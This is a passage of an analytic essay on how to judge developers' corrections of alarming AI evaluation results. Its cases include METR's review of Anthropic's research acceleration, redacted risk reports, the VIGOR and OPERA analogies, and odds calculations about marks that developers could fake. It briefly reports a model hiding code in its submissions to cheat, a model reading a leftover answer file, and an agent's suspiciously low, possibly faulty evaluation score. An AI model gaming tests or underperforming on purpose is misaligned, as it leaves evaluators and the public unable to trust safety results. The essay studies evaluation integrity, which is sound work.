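6. The alarm stands until the team has finished these steps, even if the launch date passes.

For example, METR could not have predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would hide code in its submissions, but it could foresee that models would sometimes cheat, and it had a rule for that. The rule did not cover cheating so frequent that the result depended on how it was counted. With the invented threshold of 40 hours, step 5 would make the test inconclusive, because one way of counting put the model below the threshold and two put it above. The developer could then close the loopholes and repeat the affected tasks.

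Developers would probably resist step 6 most, since a slow investigation of a false alarm could delay a harmless product for weeks. But without it, a developer could launch on time by failing to finish the investigation. The rule also gives the developer a reason to look for flaws before the test, when fixing them doesn't cause a delay.

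## Has anyone without a stake in the outcome confirmed the correction?

Most of the checks described so far depend on the developer's account of when someone logged the flaw, how long the team searched and how often it reran the test. An outside reviewer who confirms both the flaw and this account can remove much of the doubt. How much depends on the reviewer's position, and people call very different arrangements "independent".

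### Who pays, asks, looks and publishes

In the running example, a team searched for flaws after every alarm and reported a flaw in 72 false alarms and 108 true ones, which left the probability of danger at 0.60. Suppose an outside reviewer examines each report and agrees that the flaw explains the alarm for 90% of these false alarms and 10% of these true ones. When she agrees, the probability of danger falls to about 11/76, or 0.14.

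That figure depends on how often she agrees when she shouldn't. A reviewer who hopes the developer will hire her again may give it the benefit of the doubt. If she wrongly agrees in 30% of true alarms instead of 10%, the probability after she agrees is 0.33. Refusing a fee helps, but even an unpaid reviewer depends on the developer for future access.

The reviewer also needs to choose her own questions. In the earlier hacking test, the engineers corrected eight undeserved passes and never checked the failures. If a reviewer had been asked only whether those eight corrections were right, she would have confirmed all of them, and the verdict would still have been wrong.

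With the raw data, an outside reviewer can find what the developer missed or left out. The developer might report in a summary that the model read a leftover answer file in the runs it passed. The reviewer would have to read the transcripts to discover that in one of those runs, the model solved the task before it opened the file.

Finally, the reviewer must be free to publish. Suppose the developer can suppress any review it dislikes, and it asks up to five reviewers in turn until one agrees with the correction. At least one of the five would wrongly agree in 41% of true alarms. A reader who sees the favourable review and knows about this arrangement should therefore put the probability of danger at 0.38, whereas a reader who thinks there was only one reviewer would put it at 0.14.

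### When two reviewers count as one

A second opinion is most useful when the second reviewer could catch the first one's mistakes. Suppose both reviewers see only the developer's written analysis, and in 30% of true alarms that analysis omits the runs that would expose the error. In those cases, any careful reader would agree with the developer. In the other 70%, each reviewer wrongly agrees 10% of the time, as before.

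| What the reviewers examine | Probability of danger after one agrees | After two agree |
|---|---|---|
| The raw data, each separately | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| The same analysis from the developer | 0.38 | 0.36 |

If both reviewers rely on the developer's analysis, the second reviewer adds almost nothing, because an omission that misleads one misleads the other too. The figure of 0.02 is optimistic even for reviewers who look at the data separately, since two experts with similar training can make the same mistake.

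Readers can easily mistake several reports of one check for several checks. For example, twenty news outlets might all report the conclusion of the only evaluator that inspected a company's data.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

The most detailed recent case of outside review concerns how fast Anthropic's own research is speeding up. Anthropic had signs of a worrying trend but told the public that the trend fell short of a threshold, and METR then checked this interpretation against the company's internal data. Nobody claimed in this case that a test was broken.

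The worry is that AI models could speed up the development of better models, so that dangerous capabilities arrive sooner than anyone expects. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two ways to meet its threshold for this risk. One is for a model to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for capabilities to improve as much in one year as they normally would have in two.

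To judge whether the pace of progress has doubled, Anthropic must compare it with both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues. The policy also applies if Anthropic expects the doubling but hasn't yet measured it.

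Meeting the threshold creates work for Anthropic. Its plans include recording critical development activity, using AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by both staff and models, and systematically assessing models' alignment. These measures are a burden, though a much smaller one than halting research would be. The policy also recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

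### What Anthropic told the public

METR had already criticised how Anthropic handled this risk. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concerned the company's February risk report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR objected that the report's argument missed the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. It also cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like the one Anthropic had used.

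In the public version of its August risk report, which covered events up to 15 July, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025, but believed that AI had been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace since then.

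The private version, which METR read, was less reassuring, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private report's figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators (early signs that come before better test scores) implied an acceleration of 1.97.

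At that rate, a company makes 1.97 years of ordinary progress in one year, which is about 11 days of progress short of a doubling. "Not yet by a factor of 2" is literally true of 1.97, but it would also be true of 1.2. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Later public figures were higher or more precise. thezvi notes that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and that the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 estimated one of about 1.7 times.

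### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team amounted to about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews. METR published its findings on 5 November, with a separate review of the August risk report. Its independence was strong in some respects and weak in others.

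| Part of independence | METR's review of Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Who paid | METR took no fee, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse data |
| Who chose the questions | Anthropic invited the review. The interviews had a wide, predefined scope that left out particularly sensitive topics |
| Who saw the raw data | METR got most of what it requested, including scores for unreleased models. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive |
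| Who could publish | Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that it had done so and whether findings depended on what was missing |

METR has some stake in the outcome. KSL reports that METR depends on donations, and some donors presumably give because they worry about AI, which might tempt it to find danger. But METR also needs companies to keep granting it access, and while the review was under way, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, singled it out as a suitable organisation to place evaluators inside AI companies. These pressures could bias METR in opposite directions, but they may not cancel out.

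The main finding was that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based the public case for this mainly on the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

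Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. thezvi observes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and had otherwise continued at the old rate, but he thinks the unreleased models rule out that explanation. Outside reviewers working from public scores could not have settled this point.

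METR's team also hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration, according to thezvi. Reviewers' expectations are somewhat less likely to have produced a finding that contradicts them.

### How firm is the figure of 1.9?

The estimate of 1.9 is below the threshold of 2, but its confidence interval extends well above 2. If we treat the interval as a rough probability distribution, there is something like a 40% chance that the true value is above 2. The interval covers only statistical uncertainty, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true acceleration was nearer 1.3 or 3.

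Bot Mutiny reports that other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. The choice of method therefore matters here as much as it did for METR's time horizons. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

The choice of baseline is another difficulty. METR warned that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look like an acceleration. The policy's threshold requires a comparison with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much. If Anthropic once had a year at 1.3 times the average rate METR used, then 1.9 times that average is only about 1.5 times that year's pace. But if AI was already helping in 2025, METR's baseline is too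 fast for the policy's purpose and 1.9 is too low.

The index may also overstate real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check. METR noted that it could also be underestimating acceleration if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

METR was more confident about the cause. It ruled out faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to build models, as an explanation. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. On a simple reading, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72. This estimate would satisfy the policy, which requires only that automation plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling.

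Anthropic staff gave much larger figures in informal Slack polls, where those using the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR called these answers very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into them and one person's speed-up is not the same as the whole company's. METR had also been sceptical of survey evidence in its review of the February report, and it counts slightly in METR's favour that it applied the same standard to an alarming survey.

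### Had Anthropic crossed its threshold?

For the period that the August report covered, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

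Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she concluded from the public version and the wording of the policy that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold by the time METR published.

She argues that the policy's test is a doubling that Anthropic observes or expects, and that METR found one, at least approximately. It also matters under the policy whether automation could plausibly be responsible, and METR thought it mostly was. The main weakness is the baseline, since her argument depends on METR's comparison period being close enough to the one in the policy.

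Cotra also worked out how much AI would have to speed up individual researchers to have this effect.

1. Capabilities improve through more computing power and through better methods. Suppose the two used to contribute equally, one unit a year each. To double the total from two units to four without faster growth in computing power, better methods must now supply three units. Cotra uses a range of two to three times the old rate.
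2. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model in which labour and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in methods, which gives four to nine times.
3. As researchers use up the easy ideas faster, each new one takes more work. Cotra therefore guesses that the necessary speed-up today is about ten times.

She notes that her result is surprisingly close to the 12 times that staff reported. The agreement would be good evidence if the polls were reliable, because benchmark scores and employees' impressions are quite different sources. But METR had good reasons to distrust the polls, and her calculation could give five or twenty times with slightly different assumptions.

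Cotra's reading doesn't independently confirm METR's measurement. She relied on the same public figures, and she says that METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI had been redacted. She separately judges whether those figures, if correct, meet the policy's definition. Anyone can check that judgement by reading the policy.

Anthropic's own position changed quickly, as its documents for its planned stock market listing show.

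| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It had failed to identify one in time in the past, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though this was uncertain |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress |

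The last two entries don't contradict each other, as Zinner points out, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. But the filing of 10 November doesn't specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. Anthropic had therefore replaced a dispute over measurements with a forecast that outsiders couldn't examine.

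### What the redactions removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic. In the published version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material included forecasts for future models and the detailed description of the data METR had seen.

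METR acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal. Readers know that METR examined the data and reached a conclusion, but they can't check whether another competent person would reach the same one.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and the officer responsible for its scaling policy, replied on the day of publication. He wrote, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drove the acceleration would be commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would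 increase the risks METR was worried about.

The argument is persuasive for details of Anthropic's methods. If a particular training technique had doubled the company's pace, publishing it could easily double a competitor's. The argument is less persuasive for an estimate such as 1.97, because a competitor would learn hardly anything more from it than from "less than a factor of 2".

Anthropic could protect its methods and still let a second group, with no commercial ties to the company, read the full 100 pages and the underlying data and state publicly whether they support METR's conclusions. The group would need the data because a reader who relied on METR's report alone would repeat any mistake in it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, the outside body that the company consults on policy changes, can already request an external review of a risk report. According to thezvi, it did not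 do so for the August report. He has also supported a proposal that Congress subpoena the company.

McCandlish promised that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it was progressing, including where it stood against its policy. The 10 November filing included the determination and a notice that further reports would follow. On 12 November Zinner reported finding no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A company analysis could explain which forecasts changed between August and November, but it would not be independent confirmation, no matter how detailed it was.

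### Discounting or an honest difference?

Anthropic made two claims in August that deserve separate answers. It judged that it had not crossed its threshold by 15 July, and it described the evidence to the public.

Anthropic's judgement looks like an honest difference of estimate, if it differed at all. The central figure was just below two, and most of the researchers who knew the data best, including METR's, leaned the same way as Anthropic. METR's later work also partly supported Anthropic's explanation of the 2025 speed-up, finding that causes other than AI had probably played a large role late that year.

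The description is harder to defend. METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its private report, Anthropic called it plausible that the acceleration exceeded a factor of two, but the public version included only the part of the estimate below that threshold. Anthropic therefore gave an alarming result less weight in public than in private. Both versions described the same period, so new data can't explain the difference.

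Motivated discounting also requires that the company understated the result because its consequences were unwelcome, and outsiders cannot know its motive. Anthropic might have wanted to avoid the duties and publicity that come with crossing a threshold. Or a cautious editor might have removed a figure that looked confidential without considering how the remaining sentence would read. Investors could have welcomed news that the company's research was accelerating, so its financial interest did not clearly favour the lower figure.

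Anthropic's later behaviour is evidence against a determined effort to hide the acceleration. It showed METR the private report, let METR publish the criticism, and announced that it had met the threshold five days later. But a company can face lawsuits over misleading statements in a prospectus, so its lawyers may have insisted on the disclosure whatever its researchers thought. It also remains unclear whether Anthropic had already met the threshold in August. Under its own expectation clause, it had if it already expected the doubling then, even if the measured pace was only 1.97. The company's forecasts from that time would settle this, but METR has had to leave forecasts out of its public report.

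### Checking without permission

METR has also had its own results checked in this way. In November 2026 Fithian published the recalculation of METR's time horizons described earlier. Because METR had made its results public, Fithian could choose the question, examine the data and publish the answer without negotiating with anybody.

That is a stronger position than METR had at Anthropic, except that Fithian worked from METR's record of which tasks each model completed and how long people need for them. If METR overestimated the length of its longest tasks, as it suspects, applying a new statistical method to the same estimates would not remove the error. The reanalysis is independent of METR's curve but not of its measurements. To check the measurements independently, someone would need to time people on the tasks again or rerun the models.

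METR can publish its data more easily than a developer that tests for biological weapons skills can. Such a developer could still publish a table showing which numbered questions a model passed, without the questions themselves. An outsider could then recalculate a confidence interval or find out how much a verdict depends on ten disputed items, but could not judge whether those items were faulty.

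### A repair that outsiders couldn't check in time

Sometimes a skilled and willing reviewer doesn't get the chance to check a repair. Before releasing its model GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported a repair that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was unable to verify in time.

This means that on release day the public had only OpenAI's word that the repair had worked, even though a qualified outside body had been involved. The repair may still have worked, but in the running example a reader in that position should stay at 0.60 and not move to 0.14. Readers could easily make that mistake, because a report that mentions an outside institute can sound as though the institute approved the final version.

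A developer can avoid this confusion by stating which version the reviewer tested, when, and what changed afterwards. It can also give the reviewer the repaired version early enough to test it. A reviewer who needs a week to repeat an assessment can't confirm a repair that arrives two days before launch.

### What developers have to disclose or submit

STREAM is a reporting standard that sets out what developers should disclose about their chemical and biological tests so that readers can judge them. Under STREAM, developers should explain which threat a test represents, how they built and graded it, which version of the model they tested and how they tried to draw out its full ability. They should also report the model's scores, a human or other baseline for comparison, and how the results led to the conclusion.

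These disclosures would make several of the corrections in earlier sections easier to check. A reader who knows how graders scored a test can tell whether a later change to the scoring favoured the developer. If Anthropic had followed a similar standard for acceleration in August, it would have published its estimate and the uncertainty around it, and readers could have seen how close the estimate was to two. But a reporting standard can't establish that a report is accurate, because a developer could complete every item and still leave out a run that nobody else knew about.

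The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further and asks for outside testing. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators, in addition to their own staff, test models that could pose the most serious risks. A company doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

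The exception for companies that can't find an evaluator is understandable, because few organisations can assess whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. It also rightly treats a missing check as a reason for more doubt about the result. But outside evaluators can test a model without reviewing a later correction to their results. A company could have evaluators test its model in March, explain away one of their alarming results in April and release the model in May. Unless the evaluators also see the explanation and the data behind it, and can say publicly whether they agree, nobody outside the company has confirmed the correction.

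## What should be done when some marks are present and others missing?

Most corrections will have only some of the five marks. A developer might rerun a test properly, for example, but only because an alarm made it look for faults. Two older cases, one from medicine and one from physics, help show how much a missing mark matters, because we now know how they ended. In both, researchers suspected that an unexpected result didn't mean what it seemed to, and the physicists were right while the drug researchers were largely wrong.

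### Heart attacks in the VIGOR trial

The painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, won US approval in 1999. The VIGOR trial compared it with an older painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. The trial mainly tested whether rofecoxib was gentler on the stomach, and it was, with about half as many serious cases of damage. But the patients who took it also had more heart attacks. The data behind the trial's November 2000 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* contained 17 with rofecoxib and four with naproxen.

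The authors suggested that naproxen had protected the heart, as aspirin can, and presented the difference as a benefit of naproxen. This could have been true. Naproxen does reduce blood clotting, and VIGOR's results were inconclusive without a placebo group, as the review *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* points out.

But to produce a ratio of 17 to 4 by itself, naproxen would have to prevent about three-quarters of heart attacks. Observational studies suggest that it prevents about 14%. At that rate, the ratio would have been about 1.2 to 1 if rofecoxib were harmless. Naproxen's protective effect may have been real but far too small to explain the result, just as an answer key may contain real errors whose correction doesn't bring a score below the threshold.

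In December 2005, the journal's editors reported in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) that the authors had left out three more heart attacks, all in the rofecoxib group.

| | Rofecoxib | Naproxen | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the three heart attacks | 17 | 4 | 4.25 (1.39 to 17.37) |
| With them | 20 | 4 | 5.00 (1.68 to 20.13) |

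The editors had known about the three heart attacks since 2001, but assumed that the authors had learned of them too late. Then a memo dated 5 July 2000 emerged in a lawsuit over the drug. It showed that at least two authors knew about the heart attacks four and a half months before publication, and at least two weeks before they submitted their first revision. The editors also found that somebody had deleted other data on heart problems from the manuscript two days before its first submission.

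Merck answered that the three heart attacks came after a cut-off date it had fixed in advance. It had also reported them to the FDA, which published the full count in February 2001. Fixing a cut-off date normally guards against picking results, but this one didn't stop the authors from mentioning later events they knew about.

The omission changed the headline figure only modestly, but it made one of the article's reassuring claims look stronger. Some patients had a medical history that called for low-dose aspirin, which the trial didn't allow. Without the three missing cases, that small group had eight heart attacks on rofecoxib and none on naproxen, while everyone else had nine on rofecoxib and four on naproxen, a difference that could easily be chance. Including the three cases raised the nine to 12. That difference is still just short of statistical significance, but the editors called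 the article's contrast between the two groups misleading.

The obvious way to test the naproxen explanation was to compare rofecoxib with a placebo. Merck eventually got that comparison from APPROVe, a trial of whether rofecoxib could prevent colon polyps. *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* counts 46 heart attacks, strokes and similar events with rofecoxib and 26 with the placebo, among 2,586 patients. *Cardiovascular Risk of Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* gives the relative risk as 1.92. Naproxen could not explain this difference, because the trial did not include it. *ADAPT* (Nissen, 2006) recounts that APPROVe's safety board recommended stopping the trial and that Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004. By then an estimated 80 million people had taken it.

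### Neutrinos that seemed faster than light

In September 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment announced that neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, had apparently travelled faster than light from CERN, near Geneva, to Italy's Gran Sasso laboratory, 730 km away. CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* records the announcement and what followed. The neutrinos seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner than light would have, which made them 20 parts per million faster. The team had looked for a mistake for months without finding one, and it invited other physicists to try.

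Physicists had good reason to expect an error, because neutrinos from a supernova seen in 1987 had matched the speed of light to within two parts in a billion, although at much lower energies. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) cites that result, and its corrected version describes what had gone wrong.

The first rerun, in autumn 2011, didn't reveal the error. In the original experiment, protons left the accelerator in bursts lasting 10.5 microseconds, so the team had to work out statistically when the neutrinos had set off. For the rerun, CERN sent pulses lasting only three nanoseconds. The team recorded about 20 neutrinos, which still seemed to travel faster than light. This ruled out a mistake about the departure times, but the rerun used the same equipment to time the arrivals.

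The team started checking that equipment in December and had found two faults by mid-February.

- **The cable.** An optical cable brought the time from a GPS receiver to the underground clock, and its connection was poor. Less light got through, so the electronics took about 73 nanoseconds longer to register each signal. The clock therefore ran behind, and neutrinos seemed to arrive too early.
- **The clock.** The clock's oscillator was fast by 0.124 parts per million. It drifted by up to 74 nanoseconds over each 0.6-second cycle, which made neutrinos seem to arrive too late.

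Correcting only the second fault would have made the neutrinos look even faster. CERN announced both faults in February 2012 and said they needed further tests. Many news reports said that a loose wire explained everything. The physicist Matt Strassler objected on his blog that the outcome was still unclear, because the two errors had opposite effects and nobody yet knew the exact size of either.

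Cosmic rays supplied evidence independent of CERN's beam. *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up* (Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues, 2012) used muons, particles that cosmic rays produce, that had crossed OPERA and then LVD, a detector about 160 metres away. It reports 306 such muons from about 1,200 days of data. The time difference between the detectors shifted in August 2008 and shifted back in December 2011, when somebody reconnected the cable properly. The fault had therefore affected all the neutrino data, including the first rerun.

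With both corrections, the original data showed neutrinos arriving 6.5 nanoseconds early, which was within the margin of error. In March, *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (Antonello, Aprili and colleagues, 2012) reported that a neighbouring experiment with its own timing system had detected seven of the neutrinos from the autumn rerun, and all were consistent with the speed of light.

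OPERA ran again for two weeks in May, with better timing equipment. In a second paper, Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2012) put the early arrival at 0.6 nanoseconds, with an uncertainty of about three nanoseconds. Three other experiments, ICARUS, Borexino and LVD, also found no difference between the neutrinos' speed and the speed of light.

### Both cases against the five marks

| Mark | VIGOR | OPERA |
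|---|---|---|
| Search made regardless of the result | Missing. The authors explained the heart attacks after seeing them | Missing. The anomaly prompted the search |
| Same fix for reassuring results | Doubtful. The cut-off covered both groups, but all three omitted heart attacks were in the rofecoxib group | Present. The team corrected all its data, and for both faults |
| Corrected test run again | Missing when it was needed. The placebo comparison came four years later, from a trial with another purpose | Present, at the second attempt |
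| Rules and timing | Partly present. Merck said it had fixed the cut-off in advance, but the drug was already on sale | Partly present. CERN announced both faults and the May test before anyone knew how the test would come out |
| Independent confirmation | Missing. The FDA doubted the naproxen explanation in 2001 | Present. Three other experiments agreed |

OPERA's correction was right even though it lacked the first mark, so that mark isn't necessary. Earlier examples show that the other marks aren't necessary either. METR removed its unjustified penalty without rerunning any model or having planned for that mistake. If a fault affected only a single run, there are no reassuring results to fix, and an answer key can be wrong even if no outsider has checked it.

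One mark isn't enough either. If Merck's account is correct, VIGOR followed a rule set in advance, and that rule still helped keep known heart attacks out of the paper. OPERA's first rerun reproduced the error because it tested only one possible fault. A developer could make the same mistake by repairing the grading software and rerunning a hacking test without deleting the leftover answer file.

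Two cases can't show how often each mark is misleading, especially since both are well known partly because of how they ended. OPERA's physicists also had a century of evidence that nothing travels faster than light, which gave them a far stronger reason to doubt a surprising result than an AI developer has.

### Adding up the marks

In the earlier example, a developer searched its tests after every alarm, and the probability of danger after it announced a flaw was 0.60. An analyst who knows which marks each announcement has can estimate the probability more accurately than by using 0.60 for all of them.

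Suppose the developer also applied the fix to reassuring results in 75% of the false alarms but only 25% of the true ones. Seeing that mark then divides the odds of danger by three, and the probability falls to 0.33. Now suppose that written rules are present at the same rates. Dividing the odds by three again, which gives 0.14, is justified if the two marks occur independently of each other among the false alarms and among the true ones.

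This would be correct only if the two marks occurred independently, both among false alarms and among true ones. They probably don't, because a company with a good safety team, or a good publicity department, is likely to show both. Suppose that when a developer has applied its fix evenly, it also has written rules in 90% of false alarms and 70% of true ones. The second mark then reduces the odds of danger by a factor of only 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. The probability of danger is then 0.28, so the analyst learns little from the second mark that she didn't already know from the first.

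In general, each mark's likelihood ratio has to take account of the marks already counted:

odds after two marks = odds before × ratio for the first × ratio for the second, given the first

Nobody has measured these ratios for AI developers, so the analyst has to estimate them. For each additional mark, she can ask how much more often it would accompany an honest correction than a dishonest one, among developers that have the marks she has already counted.

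She should treat the third and fifth marks, the rerun and the review, a little differently because they also produce results. What matters is whether the model passes the rerun and whether the reviewer agrees. If a developer reruns its test and gets another alarm, it has the third mark, but the model now looks more dangerous.

A missing mark is also evidence, and its strength depends on how easily an honest developer could have provided the mark. The figures below are invented and start from 0.60.

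| | Present in false alarms | Present in true alarms | Probability of danger if present | Probability of danger if missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap mark | 95% | 50% | 0.44 | 0.94 |
| Costly mark | 40% | 5% | 0.16 | 0.70 |

Nearly every honest developer can provide a mark that takes little effort, so it is only mildly reassuring when present and very worrying when missing. A mark that takes a lot of effort is very reassuring when present but only mildly worrying when missing. If a developer could have regraded its earlier models in an afternoon and didn't, the analyst should ask why. If it didn't repeat a two-day trial with human volunteers and new graders, it may not have had time.

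### Which marks can a developer stage?

Once a list like this one is public, some developers will follow it because the marks are good practice, and others because they want a correction to look honest.

The first mark is probably the easiest to fake. A developer can log vague faults before every test, or call a search a routine review when the alarm prompted it, since outsiders usually have only the developer's word for how the flaw was found.

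Written rules are nearly as easy for a motivated developer to produce, since it can register them after a private trial run. A dated deposit with an outside body proves when the developer wrote the rules but not what it already knew at the time.

Applying the fix evenly is somewhat harder to fake, because the old scores change in public. But a developer can choose a fix that has no consequences for it if all its earlier models are far below the threshold or already have the strictest safeguards.

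If nobody supervises a rerun, the developer can repeat it until the model passes. This is much harder if the developer fixes the number of runs in advance and an outsider conducts them on the same version of the model. Approval from a friendly reviewer who reads only a summary is also weak evidence. Merck's case had a version of this problem, since observational studies funded by the company tended to find that naproxen had a stronger protective effect on the heart than other studies found.

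Outside review is the hardest mark to fake if the reviewer chooses the questions, sees the raw data and can publish an unfavourable answer. A developer that agrees to these terms gives up control of the outcome, which it would be reluctant to do if it knew its correction was wrong. Partial review is weaker evidence. For example, METR saw Anthropic's internal data, but Anthropic's redactions kept readers from checking most of the evidence.

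A developer's record over several years is also hard to fake. OPERA's team reported a fault whose correction would have made its anomaly larger, and a developer that is honest about its tests should sometimes announce corrections that make a model look more dangerous. If genuine errors were equally likely to raise or lower scores, ten independent corrections would all lower them only about once in 1,000 times. On FrontierMath, though, most errors had made scores too low, so a developer whose corrections to that kind of test nearly always lowered scores would look even more suspicious.

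A reader with little time should therefore look first for a supervised rerun or a free outside review. If both are missing, the other three marks are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because one determined team could produce all three in a week.

### What to do with a doubtful alarm

An analyst can think that a correction is probably right and still want the developer to keep its precautions, because that decision depends both on the evidence and on how bad it would be to drop them wrongly or keep them needlessly.

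Suppose treating a dangerous model as safe does 20 times as much harm as treating a safe one as dangerous. The developer should take precautions whenever the probability of danger is above 1/21, or about 5%, according to the rule for harmful mistakes that MacCoun described.

In the earlier example of blind review, the best-supported correction left a 0.22 probability that the model is unsafe. If the loss is 1 for restricting a safe model and 20 for dropping the precautions on an unsafe one, dropping them has an expected loss of 20 × 0.22, or 4.4, while keeping them has an expected loss of 1 × 0.78, or 0.78. The developer should still keep the precautions, even though the correction greatly changed the analyst's estimate.

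On these figures, showing that a test was void can never be enough, because it only returns the analyst to her starting point of 0.2, which is above 5%. The developer needs new evidence that the model is safe. If a model at 0.22 passes a sound rerun, the probability falls to 0.03, and the developer can lift the precautions. After the less careful search that left 0.60, one pass would lower it only to 0.14, so the model would have to pass a second independent rerun.

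The factor of 20 is an assumption that people will disagree about. At a probability of 0.22, the developer should drop its precautions only if the factor is below about 3.5. The factor also depends on the precaution. Monitoring how people use a model costs much less than cancelling its release, so a probability of 0.22 might justify monitoring but not cancellation.

### Two precautionary decisions at OpenAI

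Developers have sometimes acted this way. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI classed a model's biological capability as "High" if the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company said it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could do this, but treated it as High anyway.

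The test results were mixed. On 350 virology questions, the agent did no better than earlier models. On a set of very hard biology questions, it answered four out of ten correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Seven experts who worked with it for several hours thought it could greatly help people with laboratory experience, but it made mistakes that could delay a semi-experienced person by months.

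Some of the tests had problems as well. OpenAI had previously reported that o3 with web access scored 43% on a test of fixing faulty laboratory procedures, just above the median expert's 42%. After OpenAI did more to keep models from finding the answers online, that score fell, and every model was now below the median expert. While the outside evaluator SecureBio was running two of its own tests, the agent apparently began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning, without its usual long searches. It scored worse than o3, which seemed reassuring, but a fault may have caused the low score.

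OpenAI reasoned that its previous models had been close to High, and that several small improvements can together take a model over the threshold even if none looks important alone. It could have used the corrected laboratory score to argue that its models were still below the threshold. That argument would have had the second mark, because OpenAI had applied the correction to a model it had already released.

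An OpenAI employee quoted in Fortune (2025) said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such safeguards, which included refusing dangerous requests and sending suspicious ones to experts for review. OpenAI took the same precautionary approach with GPT-5. It still released both models, which shows that a developer can respond to a doubtful alarm without shelving its product.

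Outsiders also need to check that the precautions are real. *ChatGPT Agent*, a post on the evaluations, criticizes OpenAI for not saying whether it had put its High security controls in place, and adds that nobody outside the company could have disproved a claim that it had.

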